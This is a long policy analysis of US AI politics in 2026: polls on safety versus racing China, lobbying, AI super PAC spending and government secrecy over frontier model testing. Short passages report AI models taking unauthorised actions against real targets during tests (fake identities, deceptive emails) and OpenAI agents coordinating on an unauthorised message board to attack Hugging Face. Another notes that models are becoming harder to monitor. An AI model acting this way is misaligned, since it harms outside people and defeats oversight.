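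*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports the most direct test, a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority chose stricter rules even if that meant possibly losing the lead to China. In an earlier survey by the same company, most voters wanted America to keep its lead, so voters care about competition but care more about safety when forced to choose. A December 2025 Fox News poll found a similar preference for caution.

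The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) included counterarguments with most of its policy choices. Its 1,007 likely voters preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on AI's opportunities by 69% to 19%. The institute's reports favour regulation and its sample came from an opt-in panel, but only a large bias would reverse a 50-point margin. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll for a coalition of artists, though the coalition wants stronger copyright protection.

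### Why officials use an argument that moves few voters

The race argument can be useful to officials even if it does not persuade the public. They might believe it, use it to justify decisions they want to make for other reasons, or repeat it because it serves interests they already share with companies.

Some officials have probably believed these arguments. Transformer reports that several Biden advisers expected AGI soon and thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. They then restricted chip exports, even though this cost American companies sales. Trump refused to sign the May 2026 order after Sacks reportedly lobbied him, so he may have been persuaded too.

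Experiments don't rule out that the race argument sways senior officials, even if it has little effect on most people. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety than others, and most senior officials belong to that group. Persuading a few of them may also be enough. Adam Zelizer ran an experiment in which he briefed about 75 state legislators on real bills. According to the Niskanen Center's discussion of the experiment, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues.

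The evidence that the China argument serves as cover for other goals is how widely people use it. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. *Bipartisanship on China in a polarized America* (2023) describes competition with China as a rare point of agreement that led to a boom in bipartisan bills. An official who wants to help an industry therefore has a good reason to mention China. OpenAI cited the rivalry to support nearly everything it wanted from the Action Plan, which also looks more like a sales technique than an analysis of each policy.

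Biden's officials tried to win the AI race by keeping advanced chips from China, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that America would win by having Chinese AI run on American hardware. This disagreement weakens the claim that the race argument determines policy. It does not prove bad faith, because someone who expects AGI soon may want to deny China chips, while someone who doesn't may care more about market share.

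Financial interests explain which version of the argument people choose. Nvidia, which sells chips, called export controls misguided, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wanted them tightened. Several of Trump's AI advisers had worked for or invested in technology companies before joining the government. These ties could have shaped their views, but people who already thought AI should develop quickly were also more likely to invest in it.

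Decisions in which the race argument conflicts with another aim are better evidence of its influence. The administration put hacking risks ahead of the race with China when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and it put Nvidia's sales ahead of the race when it opposed the Gain AI Act. The argument seems to influence officials most when it supports something else they want.

Sponsors may win more support by presenting a restriction as a way to protect America's lead than by denying that there is a race with China. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71% of Republicans supported cybersecurity requirements for AI developers, compared with 65% of Democrats. A duty to protect model weights from foreign theft would fit this approach, but a ban on superintelligence would not.

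## Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies and their investors also try to influence politicians by paying lobbyists and funding election campaigns. An old economic theory predicts that such groups will usually prevail over the wider public. Financial records from the 2026 midterms allow a partial test of this theory, though they are much better evidence of what groups spent than of what the money achieved.

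### Why small groups often win

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains how a few companies can defeat millions of voters. Suppose a safety law would cost five AI companies $1 billion in total and bring 260 million adults benefits worth $2.6 billion. Each company would lose $200 million, so it would make sense to pay lobbyists $5 million to stop the law. Each adult would gain only $10, which is not worth an afternoon of campaigning. Adults would also get the $10 if other people campaigned, so many would leave the work to others.

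George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation and shape it to suit themselves, for example by keeping out competitors. In 1976 Sam Peltzman added that politicians need votes as well as industry support, so they seldom give voters or industry everything they want. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on both ideas to argue against special laws for new technologies, because he expects the largest companies to shape them.

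Olson's theory predicts that most restrictions on frontier AI will fail, and Peltzman's predicts that any that pass will be compromises. The record fits both predictions, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that many politicians dislike regulation. Stigler's theory predicts that leading developers will support rules that burden their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audit law, but the state laws do little to keep start-ups out because they exempt small developers from most duties.

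The industry is also divided, which complicates all three predictions. OpenAI wants only federal regulation, while Anthropic wants stricter rules and supports state laws such as New York's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The 2026 campaign was mostly a contest between two small groups of donors. Critics suspect that the policies Anthropic supports would benefit its business, but its leaders may also believe what they say about safety. Either way, supporters of restrictions don't have to wait for millions of voters to organise, because they have a rich company on their side.

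### What lobbying reports leave out

Federal law requires organisations that lobby Congress or federal agencies above a modest level to report their spending every quarter. The reports for July to September 2026 were due in October. Each report gives a rounded total and lists the bills and subjects discussed, but the organisation does not have to disclose which side it took, which officials it met or how much it spent on each bill.

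A lobbying report might show that a developer spent $1 million in a quarter on the FRONTIER Act, copyright and military contracts. A reader could not tell how much of that went toward the FRONTIER Act, or whether the company supported the bill. A total for all AI companies would be even harder to interpret, because it would combine lobbying for restrictions with lobbying against them.

The federal reports also omit lobbying of state governments, which have passed all the American frontier safety laws, and most advertising aimed at the public. An executive who only occasionally contacts officials may not have to register as a lobbyist. The reports also would not include a phone call like the one David Sacks reportedly made to Trump before the cancelled signing in May, because Sacks was advising the president rather than representing a client.

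### Evidence in public comments

Companies can also write to federal agencies that ask for comments on a proposed rule or policy. The lobbying reports don't cover these comments, but agencies usually publish them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture," in which companies can gain an advantage by submitting so much technical material that no one else can match it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

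Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, which included businesses, universities and civil society groups.

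The study is good evidence that companies do not overwhelm agencies with research in public comments. It doesn't show that companies lack influence, because an official may give more weight to a short letter from a leading developer than to a professor's comment with 40 footnotes. Tran and colleagues could not measure the comments' effects, partly because many of the proposals had not led to rules. They also treat the scarcity of citations in businesses' comments as clear evidence of advocacy, which goes too far because a company describing its own tests may have no outside source to cite.

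For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence. The experts named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up, more often than any other channel. Comments and lobbying reports would reveal little of this influence. The interviews recorded opinions rather than observed influence, and took place before the industry's big super PACs existed.

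### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports a light federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles federal filings, shows that $50 million of the network's $80.8 million came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

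Public First started a few months later to counter it by supporting candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its leaders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who had criticised GAAIA's preemption, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Both networks have separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

Most of Public First's money passes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given $20 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of the group's $80 million to Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's main super PAC.

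Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit on the condition that it not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition may make little difference, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donations on elections.

### Why the totals differ

Press accounts of the two networks' money vary widely because they count different things.

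| Network | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Money the network and its affiliates announced by April 2026 |
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million | Money its super PACs raised, from filings to 22 November |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Midterm spending, in a Bloomberg report |
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | Direct spending for or against candidates for Congress |
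| Public First | $80 million | Money its nonprofit said it had raised by June 2026 |
| Public First | $63 million | Midterm spending, by the group's own figures |
| Public First | $26.4 million | Direct spending by its two party arms, from filings to 1 December |

Leading the Future's lowest figure matches other accounts well. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts the group's spending on primaries at $27.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it spent about another $10 million on the general election and finished with just over $20 million. If it raised $80.8 million and kept $20 million, it spent about $60 million, of which about $23 million went to something other than direct campaigning for or against federal candidates.

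Staff, research and issue advertising could account for that $23 million, but the network's payments are hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

The gap is larger for Public First, which says it spent $63 million. The filings of its party arms, collected in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), show well under half of that. Some of the difference went to other committees, including $3 million to one supporting Scott Wiener. The nonprofit's spending on other activities may explain much of the rest, but outsiders can't easily check it.

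Neither network was among the largest spenders of 2026. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees, mostly to support Republicans.

### Why win rates mislead

Two days after the election, Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future had backed. Public First had 10 winners out of 17. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled, including Mississippi Republican Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's. Democrats have since taken her seat, according to World Journal's *川普超級政治行動委員會期中選舉幾掏空資金 共和黨仍敗*, so Leading the Future's final total is 41 or 42.

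These figures give Leading the Future a win rate of at least 85%, against 59% for Public First, but they don't show that its money worked better. If a group backs 42 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and six who each have a 50% chance, it can expect about 41 wins from the first set and three from the second, even if its money has no effect. That total of 44 out of 48 is slightly better than Leading the Future's record.

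The network did mostly choose safe seats in the general election. By late October, Sledge found, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Counting only competitive races makes Leading the Future's record look much worse. News reports name five:

| Candidate | Race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican | South Carolina, Senate | Lost |
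| Cindy Hyde-Smith, Republican | Mississippi, Senate | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican | Montana, 1st District | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican | North Carolina, 1st District | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Florida, 25th District | Won |

The network spent about $5 million backing Graham, more than it spent on any other candidate in the general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

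Even this comparison is unfair to Leading the Future, because all four losers were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), only 3% of the $345 million that the main Republican Senate super PAC spent in called races supported the winning side, compared with all of the $282 million from its Democratic counterpart. That gap is too large to be explained by worse Republican advertising. Public First's results have the same problem, since several of its losing candidates were also Republicans.

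Primaries are a better test because the candidates belong to the same party and voters often know little about them, but the networks backed likely winners there too. By July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who seldom lose.

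The money might have mattered in Valerie Foushee's North Carolina primary, where Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting her against a progressive challenger. NDTV Profit calls her win narrow, but Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed" to victory. If NDTV Profit is right, the money could have saved Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission.

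A win for a candidate backed by a super PAC network would not show that voters agreed with the network's AI policy, because many of its advertisements did not mention AI. In Texas, Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", according to Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026).

### The defeat of Alex Bores

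Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district whose member was retiring. The district is heavily Democratic, so the winner of the party's June primary was almost certain to take the seat. According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Leading the Future made Bores its first target in November 2025, when he was far from being the front-runner. The group said in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation.

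The network spent $8.2 million against him. Estimates of spending for him range from about $13 million to nearly $19 million. Sledge reports that the two opposing networks spent $21.3 million in total, which leaves about $13 million from Public First. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports nearly $19 million, but its total covers three super PACs.

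Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by at least three to two, which suggests that advertising about the two sides' AI policies did not decide the race. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also contributed $10 million to support Lasher. With Leading the Future's spending, this brought the total against Bores to about $18 million, roughly equal to the highest estimate of the money for him.

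Lasher was the favourite anyway, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The attacks may have cost Bores votes, but they also brought him publicity and money from AI safety donors. Because nobody can observe how he would have done without them, his defeat doesn't show whether they hurt him, helped him or made no difference.

The result also did little to advance Leading the Future's policies. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores and said he would not take direction from either company. The network then lost some of its donors' support because of the campaign. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October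 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The election of Wiener and Rutinel

Two other lawmakers behind prominent state AI laws did win House seats: Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Public First supported both. Miller and colleagues report that Rutinel made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign.

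Wiener's and Rutinel's victories show that a legislator can write a strict AI law and still advance, but voters may not have rewarded these laws, and Public First's money may not have mattered. Wiener ran in San Francisco, which reliably elects Democrats, and Rutinel was helped by a national swing that gained the party at least 45 House seats.

Leading the Future apparently attacked neither man, so their races don't test the effect of its attacks. Citation Needed records $8.2 million in spending by the network against congressional candidates, the same sum it records against Bores alone. After attacking Bores, the network spent its money supporting candidates instead. It may have decided that attacks backfire, or that one was enough to make its point.

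### Whether the money deters legislators

Leading the Future says it supports candidates who favour a national framework and American innovation. Public First says it wants to elect people who will require safeguards and transparency. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future is also warning other politicians that the industry will attack anyone who regulates without its input, while Public First is telling them that those who regulate will have support.

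Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for technology regulation, says Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety rules, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 Senate votes, so anyone serious about passing it should build a broad coalition.

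Election results can't show whether spending against one politician deters others. A legislator who sees a group spend $8 million against a colleague may drop a bill, and no filing or vote will record that decision. The spending against Bores could have this effect even if it gained him votes, as long as other politicians believed it had hurt him.

The cryptocurrency industry is the main precedent for the AI industry's campaign spending. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $133 million in the 2024 elections, and in May 2026 a Senate committee advanced the industry's main bill, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*. But few voters cared about cryptocurrency, while AI had become widely unpopular by 2026. Under Peltzman's theory, industry money should buy less influence when more voters are paying attention.

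Legislators kept working on AI after Bores lost. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later, and in September 107 House Democrats asked for votes on AI safeguards. This is evidence against a strong deterrent effect, but there may still be a weak one, since more members might have acted without the threat of opposition spending. Supportive spending didn't reliably secure loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

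A better test would compare legislators' AI bills before and after the attack on Bores. If the money deterred them, those facing difficult primaries should have introduced fewer or weaker bills than those with safe seats, after adjusting for each group's earlier activity. The threat also extends beyond the 2026 election, because Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028 and the $20 million it kept can worry legislators even if it is never spent.

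## What governments publish about AI safety and what they withhold

Super PACs must name their donors, although some of their money comes from nonprofits that don't have to name theirs. Governments have fewer duties to disclose their own plans for frontier AI. Secrecy about these plans also affects restrictions, because legislators can't easily strengthen, fund or replace a programme whose terms they have not seen.

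### Six kinds of information

| Kind | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft laws and orders | Bills and signed orders public, draft orders mostly leaked | Bills public once introduced | Proposals public, later drafts often leaked |
| Thresholds for intervention | Classified | None published | Public, at 10²⁵ operations |
| Agreements with developers | Announced, texts private | General memoranda public, testing terms private | Code of practice public, companies' filings private |
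| Test results | Public reports paused since June 2026 | Many published | None known |
| Incident reports | No general federal duty, state reports mostly private | No duty specific to AI | Sent privately to the Commission |
| Emergency plans | None known for frontier AI | None known for frontier AI | None known for frontier AI |

All three governments protect drafts from disclosure while they are still discussing them. Britain's freedom of information law has an exemption for policy in development, and ministers never published their frontier AI bill. EU institutions have less freedom to withhold drafts. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU's General Court ruled that the European Parliament could not routinely withhold documents from the final negotiations over a law. Even so, journalists often get such drafts through leaks before their official release.

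The public knows least about emergency plans. All three governments publish general plans or assessments for cyberattacks and other crises, and the US AI Action Plan of 2025 recommended adding AI systems to the government's playbooks for cyber incidents. But none is known to have published a plan for losing control of a frontier model, covering, for example, who could order a data centre to shut down, though secret plans may exist. No national audit office is known to have published an audit of its government's testing of frontier models.

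### The classified benchmark and the protected agreements

Trump signed the June 2026 order after refusing an earlier draft. The text published by the White House directs security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The order separately calls for a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models, with nondisclosure requirements and protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

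A developer that has nearly finished a powerful model can ask the government whether the model is covered, and the NSA director answers using the secret benchmark. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model first. Outsiders might learn nothing about this process until the model is released.

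The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require officials to publish the framework either. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and on 4 August went over it with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly through anonymous sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. One source said it did not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit models that are almost ready for launch, and their own employees would have limited access during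 the review. The limit on employee access would be unusually strict, since few proposals restrict how a developer uses an unreleased model internally.

### The information request

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmark. It quotes a White House official who reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified but said officials would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone.

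On 30 October the US government refused to disclose any of the 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it had found on its framework for reviewing AI before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

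The government cited three exemptions for withholding the framework. Exemption 1 covers classified information. The official's remark in August seems to conflict with this exemption but can be reconciled with it, because an agency may classify a document after someone requests it if a senior official is personally involved. Exemption 3 covers material that another law keeps secret.

Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice. It is a weaker ground for withholding a finished framework that officials have discussed with companies than for withholding another record, a draft of the order dated 24 May. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to apply the exemption to documents that a department had exchanged with outsiders who had their own interests at stake. The draft, dated three days after Trump cancelled the first signing,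 might show how the period of early access fell from 90 days to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

The government's main stated grounds for withholding the framework are security and internal deliberation. It did not cite Exemption 4, the usual one for trade secrets, but companies' secrets may still be part of its reasoning, since the law behind Exemption 3 could protect them.

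### What Congress, rivals and the public can check

Congress has the best chance of seeing the framework. Committees can ask for classified briefings, issue subpoenas or withhold money. They also have some leverage over GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House set up under the same order. Protect Democracy believes the clearinghouse depends on liability protections for companies that share information. Congress has recently renewed those protections only for short periods. A senior official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

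Members of Congress had apparently not seen the framework when Protect Democracy sued. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators were still asking in October how far industry had influenced the framework. Even a member who read it would also need the benchmark and the model's score to tell whether the NSA had classified a particular model correctly.

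Rival developers outside the briefings may not know whether their models would be covered or how to become trusted partners. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that such firms might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. If so, secrecy would defeat part of the framework's purpose. Nolan's sources said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, appeared to be left out. Some developers of these models feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

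A company that thinks the process was unfair to it can't sue under the order, because the order creates no legally enforceable rights. It might be able to sue under another law, but it would first need to know how officials reached their decision.

The public can observe little more than when a model comes out. A late release might result from a government request, a technical fault or a commercial decision. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that when an evaluation is hidden, outsiders also cannot tell whether a bad result came from the model or from a mistake in the test.

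The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also warns that nobody outside the agencies is in a position to catch errors, because the NSA director leads both the setting of the threshold and the decision on which models meet it. The decisions may still be right, since the NSA probably knows more about hacking than any outside reviewer, but outsiders won't see its successes or its failures.

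The public can read the September accord between Trump and the AI companies, but not the more detailed framework. The accord is a vague promise, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method.

### American and British testing

In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five major American laboratories now took part. CAISI said it could test models before and after release, that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards, and that some testing could take place in classified settings. The announcement did not include the agreements themselves, so outsiders don't know how much time CAISI gets, whether a company can veto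 publication of the results, or what either side must do after finding a serious danger.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but published only some of them. In late 2024, under Biden, it and the British institute had jointly published tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out Trump's order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Publication had not resumed in November, when Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre, since renamed to include "Super Intelligence", had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. That could bring the centre more money and attention, but could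 also make it harder to publish a finding that embarrassed the president or a friendly company.

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes much more. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's best-protected simulated company network in every completed run. The institute also disclosed the conditions that made the task easier, including its own mistake, which gave the models extra access at the start. A second December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, warned that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

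The institute has also disclosed a more serious failure. Nolan reports that during its cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. It said it was building new controls and did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets. Other laboratories can learn from that account, but they might never hear of a similar accident if it happened during an American agency's classified review.

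Britain's AI Security Institute publishes the general memoranda that the government has signed with developers, but not the detailed terms on which the institute gets access to their models. It also chooses which results to release, and nobody outside knows how many it holds back. Its budget is about eight times the $10 million a year that CAISI, its American counterpart, receives. This explains some of the difference in output, but not CAISI's pause.

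British testing also depends on American cooperation. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that in September the White House asked both companies not to share certain new models with Britain until American officials had tested them. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from testers outside the United States. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to Liam Byrne's committee, but added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

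Nothing in the reports suggests that Britain lost access because it published results. An American official described the request as a general policy for new frontier models, and Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation from Mythos 5.1. It would be worrying if publishing had been the reason, because other testers would then have an incentive to withhold their own results.

The EU has published the least from its own tests. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, but it isn't known to have published any evaluation of a frontier model. Companies that sign its code of practice send it detailed reports on their models. They have to publish summaries only if this would help others assess or reduce a systemic risk.

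### Incident reports

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report serious incidents to the state, but not to the public. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and exempts them from the state's public records act. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. From January 2027, it must publish an annual summary with the details combined and the companies' names removed.

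The reporting duties in New York and Illinois start in January 2027. New York's reports will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Both states' general public records laws would let officials withhold trade secrets. Illinois legislators also added protection for confidential information when they settled the rules on audits.

California is therefore the only one of the three that has been collecting these reports, and it has not yet had to publish a summary. The first summary may not reveal much. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a statement that "one developer lost its model weights in March" could identify the company. To keep companies anonymous, the office will have to leave out the details that would make an incident useful to study.

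Confidentiality may lead a developer to report a near miss more quickly and fully, because it doesn't expect the report to appear in the press or a lawsuit. The usual example is aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976 and publishes them without names. But there are many thousands of airline pilots, so removing a name hides a pilot's identity much better than it would hide an AI company's.

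The most detailed public account of a frontier AI incident came from a company rather than a government. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own analysis the same day. They read about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Protect Democracy cites these reports as evidence that quick disclosure is possible. They also show how much disclosure depends on the company, because OpenAI chose to invite the outside researchers and Hugging Face already knew about the attack.

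### The Seoul commitments

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement*, issued at the May 2024 AI summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, the points at which a frontier model's dangers would be severe unless reduced. Their examples included models helping people make chemical or biological weapons and models evading human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

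The Paris declaration contained no shared thresholds, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. The Seoul statement had not required anyone to report progress, so the best available check is what individual signatories have done since.

| Signatory | Relevant work since May 2024 | Public threshold |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Draft guidance in January 2025 that left developers to set their own limits, then the NSA's classified benchmark | None that officials apply |
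| Britain | Published tests and reports on trends in AI abilities | None |
| European Union | AI Act in force, and a code requiring developers to define their own levels of risk | 10²⁵ operations |
| South Korea | A national AI law in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations |
| Canada | A national AI safety institute, launched in November 2024 | None |

The EU and South Korea have published numbers, but these measure how much computing went into a model, while the Seoul statement was about what a model can do. Negotiators also settled the EU's number in December 2023, before the Seoul commitment. The American benchmark is the closest to what the ministers described, because it measures a dangerous ability directly. But it covers only hacking, and its threshold is secret, so governments can't have it in common unless the United States has shown it to its allies. When Axios asked in August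 whether foreign governments might get early access to covered models, the White House and the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

None of the five appears to have published an account of whether it kept the promise on thresholds. The signatories did better on a related goal, cooperation between their safety institutes. The institutes formed a network in November 2024 and have published results of joint tests. Joint research is much easier to deliver because it doesn't require agreement on when a government should act.

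### The chip licensing records

Congress can sometimes publish information that the executive branch has kept private. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released Commerce Department records of licences to sell AI chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips and Alibaba's was 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies.

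A Freedom of Information Act request would probably not have produced these records, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licensing information from disclosure under that law. The 2018 act does require the Commerce Department to give the information to the relevant congressional committees when the chair or ranking minority member asks. A committee can publish confidential material only if its full membership decides that withholding it would be against the national interest.

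The records gave critics of the policy exact figures, where before they had only a general suspicion. But the figures were for approved sales, and none of the chips had shipped by May. Nvidia said it had since halted shipments of the main chip involved. The figures were also six months old. They came out three weeks after the Nvidia scandal broke, when party leaders were already considering chip controls for the defence bill, so the figures' separate effect on that decision can't be measured.

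The case is still a useful precedent for the testing framework. From January, Democrats will hold every chair. Their oversight plans include chip exports and how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. But they will have a harder time getting the framework than Mast had with the licences, because no statute specifically entitles them to it. The White House could claim executive privilege, and a lawsuit over a subpoena can outlast a Congress.

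### Reasons for secrecy

Security is the best reason to keep a benchmark secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and a list of what each model can attack would help criminals. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold a document that explains who reviews a model and how to apply. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the White House has defended secrecy for aspects of the evaluation, and few critics dispute that. Britain's reports show that a government can describe alarming abilities without publishing instructions for using them, though nobody has measured whether the reports help attackers.

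The need to protect trade secrets justifies withholding a model's weights, training methods and perhaps its launch date, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding standard terms that every participating company receives.

Governments also want room to bargain. David Stasavage's *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) uses a formal model to show why public negotiations can fail. When voters are watching, a negotiator has a reason to prove loyalty to them by taking a hard line, even if a compromise would serve them better. Negotiating in private weakens that pressure but makes it harder for voters to tell whether the negotiator is working for them.

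In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the US central bank agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Hansen, McMahon and Prat used software to analyse what members talked about in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). Inexperienced members avoided some debate, as the earlier study would suggest, but they also came better prepared, and the researchers thought the benefits probably outweighed the harm.

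These studies support negotiating in private more than they support keeping the results private. Obernolte and Trahan negotiated GAAIA in private for months and then published all 269 pages, which let critics find the flaws in its preemption clause. The White House also negotiated in private but did not publish the result.

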